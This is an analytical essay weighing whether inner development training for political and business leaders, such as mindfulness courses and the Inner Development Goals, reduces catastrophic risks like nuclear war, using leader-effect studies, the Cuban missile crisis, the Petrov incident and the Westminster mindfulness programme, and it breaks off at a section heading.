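# Lowering catastrophic risk through the inner development of political and business leaders

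## The claim and its terms

Inner development is the deliberate training of attention, emotion, self-knowledge, compassion or judgement, rather than facts or techniques. Meditation teachers, coaches and business schools offer it to people who run companies and governments, mostly to help them reduce stress or lead teams better. Some advocates think it would also make leaders less likely to bring about a catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently damages its prospects. The standard examples are nuclear war, runaway climate change and a disaster caused by artificial intelligence.

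In the strongest version of the case, proponents argue that a small number of people make decisions on which a very large number of lives depend, and that their power has outgrown their wisdom. These people get frightened, tired, vain and angry like anyone else. Proponents argue that training can improve attention, temper and concern for others, and that it costs almost nothing compared with an energy transition or a missile shield. It would therefore be exceptional value for money if it made the right few hundred people even slightly better at deciding.

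This is a theory of change, meaning a stated causal chain from an activity to the result it is meant to bring about. The chain has four links:

1. Taking part: a leader with real power over the risk does the training, and does enough of it to matter.
2. Change in the person: the training alters how the leader attends, feels or reasons, and the alteration lasts.
3. Change in decisions: the altered leader chooses differently when it counts, and in the safer direction.
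4. Change in outcomes: the different choice makes the catastrophe less likely, and nobody else undoes it.

In one hypothetical case, officers report incoming missiles to a head of government and give her a few minutes to respond. For the theory to work, she must have taken a course, perhaps years earlier, that still makes her steadier under fear than she would otherwise be. Her steadiness must lead her to doubt the report, though it could just as well lead her to order the counter-strike calmly. And if she decides not to launch, her generals and allies must not launch either.

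Because every link has to hold, their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each of the four links holds half the time, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds one time in sixteen. An advocate can answer that one in sixteen is plenty when the stakes are this high. The question is then what else the same money and effort could achieve. But an advocate can't treat evidence for one link as evidence for the rest. If a course helps executives sleep better, that is some evidence for the second link but not yet for the third.

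### What the leaders would do

Mindfulness means attending to present experience on purpose and without judging it. The word also covers the practices that train this. Most eight-week mindfulness courses derive from one that Jon Kabat-Zinn began for hospital patients in Massachusetts in 1979. A group meets once a week for two hours or a little more. The teacher leads a practice, such as sitting and following the breath, or a "body scan", in which people lie down and move their attention slowly from the feet to the head. When their minds wander, they try to notice this and return to the practice. The group then talks about what they noticed. The teacher gives them recordings and asks them to practise daily at home, often for 45 minutes. Many courses add a day of silence near the end.

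Compassion practice uses much the same posture for a different purpose. The participant thinks of someone she loves and silently repeats a wish for that person's safety and happiness, then extends the wish to herself, a stranger, and finally someone she finds difficult. In group courses, people also practise listening to one another in pairs without interrupting or offering advice.

On a residential retreat, participants alternate sitting and walking meditation from early morning until night, usually in silence, with a talk from the teacher and an occasional short interview. Retreats for executives tend to be less strict and allow more conversation. An eight-week course involves about 20 hours in class and, for diligent participants, perhaps 35 hours of practice at home. A strict silent retreat can exceed that total within a week.

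A reflective diary needs no teacher. Psychologists who study wisdom mostly study wise reasoning, which means admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other perspectives and seeking compromise. To train it, they have people write for a few minutes about a difficult event of the day in the third person, for example "she lost her temper" instead of "I lost my temper". The distance is supposed to make it easier to see the other side of a quarrel.

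Stage-based coaching rests on vertical development, the theory that adults pass through stages of increasingly complex thinking. Leadership programmes try to speed up this progress. The coach first estimates the client's stage from an interview or from how the client completes unfinished sentences. In a typical session, the client then names a goal, lists what he does that works against it, and looks for the fear or assumption behind that behaviour, which he later tests in a small way at work. The developmental psychologists Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey call a stage near the top of their scheme the self-transforming mind. *The Inner Leader in Transformative Leadership* (Briciu, 2024) describes it as an ability to be aware of the inner and outer worlds together and to adapt one's worldview to new situations. Briciu goes further than most coaches and wants leaders to work through past trauma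 as well, arguing that they otherwise act out old injuries on the people below them.

### The Inner Development Goals

Much of the movement's current vocabulary comes from the Inner Development Goals, a non-profit initiative. According to Inner Development Goals (2021), the initiative's account of its first phase, it grew out of a gathering of adult-development scholars in April 2019 on Ekskäret, an island in the Stockholm archipelago. Three organisations (the Ekskäret Foundation, 29k and the design firm The New Division) took up the idea the following year. They were worried about disappointing progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals on issues such as poverty, health and climate that the United Nations set in 2015 for the year 2030. The founders thought progress was poor because people discussed what ought to happen but hardly ever how to build the skills of those who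 had to make it happen.

The organisers ran a survey asking which abilities, qualities or skills respondents believed were essential for getting closer to the goals, and 861 people gave full answers. About half were Swedish and another 30% came from elsewhere in Europe, while 50 people came from Latin America, Africa and the developing countries of Asia combined. The respondents included 262 organisational consultants, coaches and leadership-development professionals, 50 researchers and 43 sustainability managers. Two scholars sorted the answers into categories, and 813 people ranked the resulting 22 items in a second survey. The organisers had planned to keep between seven and ten items, but they kept all 22 and added one more.

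A survey like this can show which qualities practitioners prize, but not that leaders who have those qualities get better results, let alone that training supplies them. The organisers acknowledged that they had no resources for a thorough literature review and that the list was probably biased by who had answered. They deliberately left out factual knowledge, which several respondents had asked for, because they wanted a framework of non-technical skills.

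The current version, Inner Development Goals' *Inner Development Guide* (2025), draws on a much larger consultation of more than 21,000 people in 165 countries. It keeps the original five dimensions and now has 25 capacities.

| Dimension | Capacities |
|---|---|
| Being | inner compass; integrity and authenticity; openness and learning mindset; self-awareness; presence |
| Thinking | critical thinking; perspective skills; systems thinking; long-term orientation and visioning; creativity |
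| Relating | appreciation; connectedness; humility; empathy and compassion; forgiveness |
| Collaborating | relationship-building; inclusive mindset and intercultural competence; co-creation; communication; mobilisation |
| Acting | courage; hope and optimism; conscious use of resources; proactivity; resilience |

Since 2021, the list has dropped complexity awareness, sense-making, trust and perseverance. It has added forgiveness, resilience and frugality, among others. The first organisers had considered and rejected frugality, which has now returned under "conscious use of resources". Some of the capacities are close to things psychologists measure; "presence", for example, is more or less mindfulness. Others are similar only in name. The Guide defines humility as responding to a situation without concern for one's own importance, whereas the humility in wise reasoning is knowing how little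 one knows, and a leader could easily have one without the other.

The list is also not a course. Inner Development Goals says on the web page introducing its *Inner Development Guide* that the Guide is not in itself a training curriculum. On the same page, it treats how to measure self-awareness or empathy without relying on self-reports as an open question. The first two links of the chain therefore have to come from somewhere else.

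### Sufficient, necessary or useful

Advocates disagree about how much inner change can do, and a single advocate's position often shifts from one page to the next. Three versions of the claim are worth separating because they need very different evidence.

The boldest version of the claim is that inner change is sufficient, so that once leaders are transformed, the rest follows. Hardly anyone asserts this outright. *The Inner Work of System Leadership* (2026) comes closest. It was written by Kania, Ruparell, Hal Hamilton, who directs the Sustainable Food Lab, and Peter Senge of MIT, who did much to popularise systems thinking. In a 2015 article, three of the four argued that no organisation can solve a complex problem alone and that leaders should therefore cultivate leadership in others. They already treated the link between a leader's inner state and outer results as a key gateway to such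 leadership, and ten years on they think the link needs far more attention than it gets. Their first principle is that transforming a system begins with transforming ourselves. In the mechanism they describe, a leader learns to hold her own pain and defensiveness in awareness without acting on it, her habits shift, and in time the people and institutions around her come to mirror her new habits.

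"Begins with" is a claim about order, but Kania and colleagues hedge it heavily. They complain about would-be system leaders who never move beyond focusing on themselves, and they insist that inner work is collective, done in circles and teams. One of their examples is a team that stops a meeting when it senses people becoming reactive, says what is happening, and returns to its shared agreements before continuing. They give no reason to expect the mirroring to reach beyond the people in the room, to a rival company or a hostile state. Their evidence is their own experience, plus cases such as Teach For Cambodia, whose young teachers practise journaling, breathwork and "empathy walks" and say they are more hopeful and better able to manage stress afterwards.

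The second version of the claim is that inner change is necessary but not sufficient. Its clearest statement is *The system within* (2024), by Bristow, Bell and colleagues. They wrote the paper for Earth4All, the project behind *Earth for All*, a report to the Club of Rome that proposed five policy "turnarounds" to avoid ecological and social collapse. Jamie Bristow works on policy for the Inner Development Goals and used to direct The Mindfulness Initiative, a British policy institute. Bristow and colleagues argue that governments already have the policy instruments, technology and money to act, but are acting far too slowly. They think the explanation must lie in the minds that built the present system and keep it going. They point to distracted attention, bias towards existing beliefs, fear that hardens into hostility, and a worldview that treats people as separate from nature. All of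 these can change, they argue, some of them through training. They are firm that neither inner factors nor external levers are enough alone. In a short article with the same title on Earth4All's site, Bell and Bristow call for a "dual approach" and a sixth turnaround, towards the inner.

The puzzle is real, but it has a competing explanation. Governments may fail to act because acting would lose them votes, revenue or advantage over their neighbours, and a wiser minister would face the same losses.

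A strict necessity claim is also very easy to refute, because one counterexample is enough. Suppose two hostile governments sign an arms treaty because inspection has become cheap, and neither leader has changed. Bristow and colleagues could reply that presumably nobody signs a treaty unless some belief has shifted, since they use "inner" to cover culture, relationships and shared beliefs as well as private feeling. But if "inner" is that broad, the claim is close to true by definition and gives no particular reason to teach ministers to meditate. Even where some capacity is necessary, training may not be, because voters or boards could choose people who already have it.

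The third version is much weaker. It holds that inner development is one of several useful ways to lower catastrophic risk, and is worth pursuing if it lowers that risk more than the same effort would elsewhere. *Under Pressure and for a Higher Purpose* (Hasson, 2023), a working paper that the UN Development Programme commissioned but does not endorse as its own view, fits this version. Hasson adopts a scheme of four "shifts", in structures, relationships, behaviour and inner experience, and places the inner shift at the level of the individual, beneath governance cultures and institutions. She thinks individuals have to start change at any level. She also asks whether focusing only on individual capacities might end up condoning individualistic, even autocratic, leadership.

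The Inner Development Goals initiative makes more than one version of the claim. The Guide's slogan, "Our World Will Not Change Unless We Do", is an unqualified necessity claim. The page about the Guide makes the softer claim that without inner capacities, external solutions "may be limited, too slow or short-lived". *We bring the power of inner development*, the initiative's page about itself, says that inner abilities "complement and accelerate" policy and technology, which is the lever version. These differences aren't dishonest, since slogans are usually bolder than the text that explains them. But a critic who attacks the slogan and a defender who relies on the softer statements will be arguing about different claims. Trials of training can support only the lever version, because it requires a measurable improvement rather than a universal law.

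These texts are also not independent sources. Five of the seven people who wrote the Earth4All paper appear on the Inner Development Goals' page as staff, board members or scientific advisers, and Senge is an adviser too.

### Global challenges and named catastrophes

The claim is about catastrophic risk, but this literature discusses catastrophes surprisingly little. The Guide refers to "urgent challenges" without naming any catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues write about collapse, and they discuss climate change throughout their paper, but they mention artificial intelligence only in passing, in a list with authoritarianism and disinformation. Kania and colleagues mention climate in a list with poverty reduction, health care and education, and draw most of their examples from schools and teams. None of the three discusses nuclear war, the case in which a single leader's state of mind most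 obviously matters.

Evidence about decisions is even scarcer. Kania and colleagues describe a group of senior leaders who had fallen out and who moved from blame to trust when invited to hold "multiple truths", but they don't report what the group then decided. Bristow and colleagues cite findings that compassion raises support for policies to limit climate change, but these findings concern attitudes. They also point to the 2019 mayoral election in Istanbul, which a campaign of "Radical Love" won. Their most ambitious example is a free six-month programme of personal and cultural education that reached up to a tenth of adults in the Nordic countries and, they report, is believed to have been crucial to the success of democracy there. If that is right, it supports educating citizens, which is different from training leaders. Bristow and colleagues also decline to make separate "inner" policy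 recommendations, because they think this would reinforce the split between inner and outer that they want to heal.

The vagueness matters because the two kinds of problem are so different. Work on the Sustainable Development Goals is slow, involves thousands of people and leaves room to correct mistakes, and patience and good listening plausibly help with it. Very few people decide whether to launch on a warning, and they have only minutes and no second attempt. If someone named a specific decision, such as a launch order or the approval of a coal plant, others could ask what a calmer or kinder person would have done in that position and how much freedom they would have had.

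## How much depends on one leader's judgement

The worry that humanity has gained power faster than wisdom is much older than the inner development movement. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that technology had given people the power to alter the whole planet, and that this called for more foresight than they had ever needed. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, starts from the same worry. Ord argues that for most of history humans could not have destroyed themselves, and that natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes were very unlikely to wipe them out in any given century. He dates the change to the first atomic test in July 1945. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years, with nearly all of the risk coming from human activity.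 These figures are his own judgement rather than measured frequencies.

Sagan and Ord, however, find wisdom lacking in humanity as a whole, while inner development trains individuals. Ord writes about civilisation as if it were a single agent that could be more or less prudent or patient. But a civilisation can be reckless even when most of the people running it are sensible, because each of them handles only a small part of the problem. It can also be fairly prudent under mediocre leaders if its treaties and inspectorates work. Anyone who uses Sagan's worry to justify a course for ministers has to show that individuals lack this wisdom and that leaders make enough of a difference to the risk.

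### The case for moral enhancement

The best-known attempt to locate the problem in people is *Unfit for the Future* (2012), by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those near to them, discount the distant future, and feel far more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow. Persson and Savulescu argue that this psychology was good enough when nobody could hurt more than a few neighbours, but not now that people can cause "ultimate harm", an event that would make worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever.

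An earlier paper of theirs sets out the argument in five steps, which the bioethicist John Harris quotes in full in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). First, it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. Second, scientific progress lets ever smaller groups, and eventually individuals, harm millions. Third, even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do so, a huge population will contain some of them. Fourth, a moral improvement large enough to rule this out is not available and will not be soon. Fifth, scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse until effective means of moral improvement exist. Persson and Savulescu mainly have in mind drugs and genetic methods that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, though they concede that such treatment is possible today "only to a very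 small extent".

Persson and Savulescu's argument doesn't favour a programme for leaders, though advocates of inner development might welcome its diagnosis. Its third step is about the worst few people among billions, and training several hundred presidents and chief executives would not stop a lone person from making a pathogen. On climate change, Persson and Savulescu blame voters who will not accept sacrifices at least as much as the politicians those voters choose.

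Harris's most famous objection concerns freedom and draws on *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that freedom lies in the gap between knowing the good and doing it. If a treatment closed that gap, people would do right because they had to, and there would be no virtue in it. Persson and Savulescu answer with a thought experiment about a "God Machine", a computer that predicts everyone's decisions and intervenes only to prevent atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that people would keep extensive freedom under such a machine, and that sparing the victims justifies the restriction. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris asks whether anything could count as a moral enhancement if it denied people the chance to choose for themselves to try to be good.

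Harris has a point about the word "enhancement". *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) makes the related point that if only a person's freedom of action changes, they may keep every bad motive and merely be unable to act on it. But both points are about what to call the machine, and a would-be mass murderer's freedom to succeed seems worth very little next to the victims' lives. None of this applies to a prime minister who chooses to take a meditation course. Harris even recommends some practices similar to inner development, including wide reading and, perhaps above all, learning to imagine being on the receiving end of one's own conduct.

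His less famous objections apply better to the inner development of leaders. He doubts that any treatment could weaken bad aversions without also weakening good ones. Someone who felt no strong aversion to a torturer would be worse for it, and a leader who had learned to meet everything with equanimity might have the same problem. He also thinks that prejudice rests largely on false beliefs, and that evidence and education are therefore the obvious cure.

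Harris's objection to the first of the five steps is weaker. He points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, probably saving all 290 people on board within a few minutes. But Schuringa could only save them because someone else had put them in danger. A rescuer has to be close enough to act when an emergency happens, while a person with a weapon can choose when to kill many people.

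In their first reply, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu stand by the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit, and add that traditional moral education is probably insufficient to prevent the destruction of life on Earth. Both sides of this debate raise a problem for inner development. Persson and Savulescu are the philosophers most worried about human character, yet they think education of this general kind is too weak. Their critic has faith in education but thinks much of its power lies in knowledge and reasoning, and the Inner Development Goals deliberately left factual knowledge off their list.

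Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell dispute the diagnosis that evolution fixed human morality at the level of the tribe. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that it gave people a flexible moral psychology that responds to conditions. Where disease, raids and scarcity threaten a group, its members become hostile to outsiders, and where life is safe and prosperous, they can extend their concern much further. The abolition of slavery and the spread of women's rights happened within a few generations, too fast for genetic change to explain. On this view, how far people extend their concern depends mostly on the surroundings that institutions create, so reformers should start by changing those surroundings.

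Persson and Savulescu can reply that somebody has to build the institutions, and that the ones needed against climate change would impose costs on the voters who have to approve them. Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, thinks they have misjudged that example because the ecological crisis is more complex than they suppose. The historical record seems to support Buchanan and Powell, since people with ordinary dispositions built institutions that changed how later generations behaved. A defender of leader training could still say that a few unusual people led the way. People have long debated whether such leaders mattered or whether others would have done the same a decade later, and economists have found ways to test at least part of that question.

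### Leaders who died and managers who moved

A leader's effect on the economy is hard to measure because leaders aren't assigned at random. Booms help incumbents stay in office and recessions help remove them, so a long run of good years may be the cause of a president's long tenure rather than the result of her decisions. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. Their records cover 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and 57 of the deaths had usable growth data before and after. The most common cause was heart disease, which is presumably unrelated to the business cycle. Jones and Olken excluded assassinations because a failing economy might provoke one.

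For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and after, and tested whether the change, up or down, was unusually large for that country. On the whole it was, although the evidence was not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would occur about 2% of the time in one of their tests and about 6% in the other. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely leaders differ) better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, which is a lot. For the 29 autocrats in the sample the figure was 2.1 points, and for the 22 democratic leaders they could detect no effect. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine cases where the country had no political parties and undetectable in the 15 where it had some.

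The most dramatic case is China, where growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. Mao's successors differed from him in ideology, allies and economic policy as well as in character. The figure of 1.5 points is not an estimate of what training could do, because it comes from cases where a leader died and was replaced, and a course changes at best a small part of a leader.

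Jones and Olken also looked at war. They scored each country from 0 for no armed conflict to 3 for a major one and found no unusual change in either civil or external conflicts after a leader's death. They warn that wars are rare enough for a sample of this size to miss a real effect. Still, this is the closest any of these studies comes to catastrophic risk, and the result does not support the theory.

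In *Leadership or luck?* (2021), Berry and Fowler addressed a different concern, that leaders can seem to matter simply because outcomes vary from one period to the next. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders many times, keeping the length of each leader's tenure. If growth follows the real tenures more closely than the shuffled ones, leaders probably differ in their effects. Their data on American mayors show most clearly why this check is needed. Randomly shuffled terms appeared to explain 61% of the variation in city employment, and the real terms did no better than chance would predict.

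For world leaders between 1876 and 2010, only three of 1,000 shuffled sequences of leaders fitted growth better than the real one. Berry and Fowler attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to differences between leaders, and their estimate for a leader one standard deviation above average is again about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For countries that were always autocracies, the estimate is about two points, though the evidence was borderline. They found substantial effects in countries that switched between systems, and no effect in countries that were always democracies. American governors made a detectable difference to state revenue and property crime, but not to incomes or jobs.

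Easterly and Pennings (2020) question the contrast between political systems. In *Leader Value Added*, they estimated each national leader's contribution to economic growth separately and found that few leaders stood out statistically, and that those in non-democracies were no more likely to do so. They also found that average growth during a leader's time in office is nearly useless as a measure of what the leader contributed. Anyone using a country's growth to judge whether a course had improved its president would have the same problem.

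The evidence on companies conflicts more sharply. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tested whether managers' habits moved with them, following slightly more than 500 top managers who had worked for at least three years in each of two large American firms. The sample covered about 600 firms between 1969 and 1999. When a manager's first firm carried 1% more debt than expected, the second tended to carry about half a percent more. A statistical model of firms' decisions explained more of the variation when it included managers' identities, by over four percentage points on average and by about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. A manager in the top quarter raised the return on assets by about 3%, while one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much.

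Bertrand and Schoar then repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier. The resemblance between the two firms almost vanished, which suggests that the changes came after the manager arrived. But they don't claim to have measured a causal effect, since boards choose managers and may choose them for their style. For example, a board that wants to buy other companies may hire someone who likes acquisitions. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) tracked managers in the same way and found that which manager a firm had also helped to explain its exposure to market-wide risk.

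Berry and Fowler applied their shuffling test to chief executives at nearly 600 firms and found a significant effect on only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash the firm held. With nine tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. They argue that earlier methods, including Bertrand and Schoar's, wrongly credit slow trends within a firm to whoever was in charge. The two studies also address somewhat different questions. Managers may well have a recognisable style that they carry from job to job, even if the differences between a typical firm's chief executives are too small to stand out from its normal fluctuations.

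Two things could explain why autocrats make more difference than elected leaders and chief executives. One is constraint, because a legislature, rival party or board can block good ideas as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken suggest that democratic institutions might have stopped Mugabe in Zimbabwe but also Deng Xiaoping in China. Alston, Alston and Mueller (2021), in *Leadership and Organizations*, expect a change of leader to matter more where the right to decide is concentrated. The other possible explanation is selection. If elections and hiring committees pick people of similar quality, replacing one with another changes little, even though replacing one with someone chosen at random might change a lot. Berry and Fowler point out that their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

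On either explanation, the result is discouraging for a course that makes an executive somewhat calmer. Chief executives presumably vary a lot in calm, humility and kindness, yet Berry and Fowler found little trace of this in company results. A small change in one executive, within the normal range, would probably make no detectable difference either. But growth and profit are poor measures of a leader's effect on catastrophic risk. A country's growth depends on millions of people's decisions, so an American president may have no detectable effect on it and still be able to start a nuclear war with a single order.

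### What makes a decision one person's own

Discretion is how free a leader is to choose, given the limits set by rules, rivals, voters, boards and advisers. The same leader has more of it for some decisions than for others. An American president needs Congress to pass a carbon tax but can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent.

A leader's discretion over a decision depends partly on who else must agree to it. Political scientists call anyone whose consent is necessary a veto player. The people who carry out an order can sometimes limit the leader's discretion too, by delaying the order, querying it or refusing to follow it.

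How much depends on a leader's judgement also varies with the time available. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and once officers have detected it and passed on the warning, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. That leaves hardly any time for advice, so the president's temperament should count for more. But the president also has no time to devise new options, and mostly chooses among those that planners drew up long before. If there is a week to decide, advisers can change a leader's mind, and over ten years voters and successors can undo whatever the leader did.

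Patience is valuable when better information is on its way, for example from a second sensor, and the leader has time to wait for it. A leader who knows how often the sensors fail has a better reason to wait than one who is merely calm.

### Cuba, 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. At the first meeting that day, he told his advisers that the United States was certainly going to take the missiles out, and many of them favoured air strikes. Because the Soviet government did not know what he had seen, he could let his advisers argue for almost a week before he announced anything. By the end of that week he had settled on a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down. If Kennedy had had to decide in ten minutes, he might well have ordered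 air strikes. He chose the blockade largely because he had secrecy, time and advisers who disagreed with one another.

Kennedy's own judgement is easier to see on 27 October, when a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. His advisers had agreed earlier that week that the United States would respond to such an attack by striking a missile site, but he held off. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey, although most of the wider group of advisers had argued against a trade. Another president with the same information could easily have decided differently.

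Khrushchev's behaviour is harder to explain by temperament. He caused the crisis by shipping the missiles to Cuba in secret, and he ended it on 28 October by agreeing to withdraw them, which badly damaged his standing. He was the same man he had been five months earlier, but he had come to see how close war was, partly because Fidel Castro had written to him urging a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Fear and new information, rather than any training, seem to have made him more careful.

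Neither leader was fully in control. Soviet officers fired at the spy plane without Moscow's permission. The Americans greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that these troops had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. An invasion might therefore have started a nuclear war that nobody in Washington expected, so Kennedy had even stronger reason to hold back than he knew.

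People far below the two leaders also had to make decisions during the crisis. On 27 October, American crews dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost touch with Moscow, its batteries were low, and the heat inside was extreme. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board who told the story decades later, the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped to talk him out of it, and B-59 surfaced.

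Other submariners from the mission doubted that the captain came so close to firing, and accounts differ on whether he formally needed Arkhipov's consent. If Orlov's version is right, Arkhipov's steadiness mattered a great deal. His rank also mattered, because it gave the captain a reason to listen, and so did luck, because Arkhipov happened to be on this submarine rather than one of the other three that sailed.

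### Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the command centre outside Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

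Petrov later said he had judged the alarm false because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted a system that was new and that he knew well as an engineer, and ground radar had not confirmed the report. He admitted that he had been far from certain, and said that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the warning on as genuine. Saying "false alarm" with sirens going off took nerve, but that nerve would have been useless or even harmful without the technical knowledge behind his judgement.

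People often call Petrov the man who saved the world, which may be true but is hard to establish. He could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him without support from radar, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order a response. But relations with the United States were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and nobody can be confident that his superiors and the leadership would have waited.

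Arkhipov and Petrov are weak evidence for inner development because neither was the kind of leader the programmes aim at. Training duty officers and submarine crews might be more useful than a retreat for heads of government, and technical drills or a second sensor might be better still. Near misses are also a biased sample, since they include only cases where somebody or something stopped the disaster. Accounts of them may overstate the role of individual judgement, because a calm person makes a better story than an empty radar screen.

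### Where one decision matters

The major catastrophic risks differ greatly in how far they depend on a single choice.

| Risk | Who decides | Time available | Room for one leader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch on a false warning | A head of government, relying on officers who interpret the warning | Minutes | Very large, though the officers' judgement comes first |
| Nuclear war growing out of a crisis | At least two leaders and their field commanders | Days or weeks | Large, but one side's restraint may not be enough |
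| Runaway climate change | Many governments, firms and electorates | Decades | Usually small; larger in the biggest emitters, where successors can still reverse a policy |
| Engineered pandemic | Whoever makes or releases the pathogen; officials decide on the response | Years of preparation, then days or weeks | Small over the release, larger over the response |
| AI disaster | Executives at a few developers, and the governments that regulate them | Days to years | Large over a single release, smaller over the whole field because rivals may go ahead |

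The argument from a leader's state of mind is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next century at about one in 1,000, against one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in ten for AI that does not share human aims. On those estimates, the risk that depends most clearly on one person is a small part of the total. Its share would be larger if we also counted wars that kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors to rebuild, since nuclear war is much more likely to do that than to cause an existential catastrophe.

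## Which leaders take part, and in what

Members of several parliaments, some EU officials and at least one president have taken an inner development course or learned a practice. None of these programmes was intended to reach the people who would handle a nuclear warning. Most of the evidence about the programmes' effects comes from interviews with participants or questionnaires they filled in.

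### The British Parliament

The best-documented programme began at Westminster in early 2013. The economist Richard Layard, who sits in the House of Lords, and the Labour MP Chris Ruane asked Mark Williams of the Oxford Mindfulness Centre for a course and invited every member of both houses. The first group had 22 members from several parties, according to Mindful, a magazine about meditation. *Mindfulness in Westminster* (Ormston and Bristow, 2023) reports that ten years later, more than 300 members and about 800 staff had taken part in some form of training. Ormston directs The Mindfulness Initiative, Bristow's former institute, so that account comes from the programme's supporters.

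Williams and two colleagues had developed the method to keep people from relapsing into depression. In the lighter parliamentary version, groups of five to 25 politicians met for 75 minutes a week over eight weeks. They practised short meditations on the body and the breath, and teachers encouraged them to eat, walk and listen with full attention. The course also included a "befriending" meditation, a form of compassion practice, and teachers asked participants to perform random acts of kindness during the week.

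The parent course also teaches that "thoughts are not facts", meaning that a person can treat a thought as a passing mental event before deciding whether to believe it. A leader who could do this with the thought "we are under attack" might well look for a second source before acting. But the course was designed for thoughts such as "I am a failure", and the habit may not carry over to a military briefing.

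When the pandemic closed the building, the course moved online and shrank from ten hours of class time to six, compared with about 20 in a standard eight-week course. The training company Awaris now teaches it in one-hour sessions, with more neuroscience and more about office life. Members can also drop in to weekly practice sessions, and some used to attend silent days on Sundays.

Parliament has roughly 1,400 members at any one time, and more people than that served over the seven years to 2020. Organisers counted 350 politicians who had taken some part in an introductory course by then, so the share who took part is less than a quarter. "Some part" could mean attending for one evening, and neither Ormston and Bristow nor the organisers say how many people finished.

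The most visible political result has been more support for mindfulness. In 2014, politicians who had taken the course formed an all-party parliamentary group, an informal cross-party body without legislative powers. A year later, the group published *Mindful Nation UK*, which reviewed the evidence on mindfulness in health, education, criminal justice and the workplace and recommended policies for each. This suggests that a course can influence what politicians campaign for, but it is little evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

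### What the politicians said

Between September and November 2021, researchers interviewed 18 British politicians who had trained and four of their teachers. Most of the politicians said the training helped them cope with stress. Many described a short gap between feeling angry and replying, in which they could decide not to send an email or make a remark. They also said they listened better to opponents and saw them more as human beings, particularly those they had sat with in class.

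The politicians were more cautious about claiming that the training had affected politics itself. One said it had given him a wiser perspective on divisive issues but was careful not to claim that it had made anyone readier to compromise. Ormston and Bristow quote Desmond Swayne, a former Conservative minister, as saying that it made him no less ideological but helped him be civil during the arguments over Brexit. Caroline Lucas, then a Green MP, thought that if mindfulness was only about civility, it wasn't for her. None of the people Ormston and Bristow quote describes a vote or a policy that the training changed.

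Interviews like these are a good way to find out what participants value and what a later trial should measure. They can't show that the course caused the changes, because there was no comparison group and nobody tested the politicians beforehand. People are also poor at remembering how irritable they were three years ago. The researchers acknowledged that their interviewees were probably biased in favour of mindfulness. The politicians had chosen to take the course, and the researchers recruited them through The Mindfulness Initiative, writing only to 66 politicians they thought likely to agree. Fewer than a third accepted. Two members of the research team were also affiliated with the institute.

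*Mindfulness in Westminster* provides little separate evidence. It draws on interviews with around 20 politicians. Otto Simonsson of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm did the research for it, and several of the same remarks appear in both publications.

Even if the course did bring opponents closer, meditation may not have been the reason. One participant wondered whether the group setting had done it, and almost everyone Ormston and Bristow asked partly credited the group and the teacher. Politicians from rival parties rarely meet without something to argue about. Alan Howarth, a Labour peer and former minister, pointed out that they already valued select committees and foreign delegations for the same reason. Another cross-party activity, such as a choir, might do as much good. To find out, someone would have to compare a mixed-party meditation class with a mixed-party group that did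 something else.

### France and Sweden

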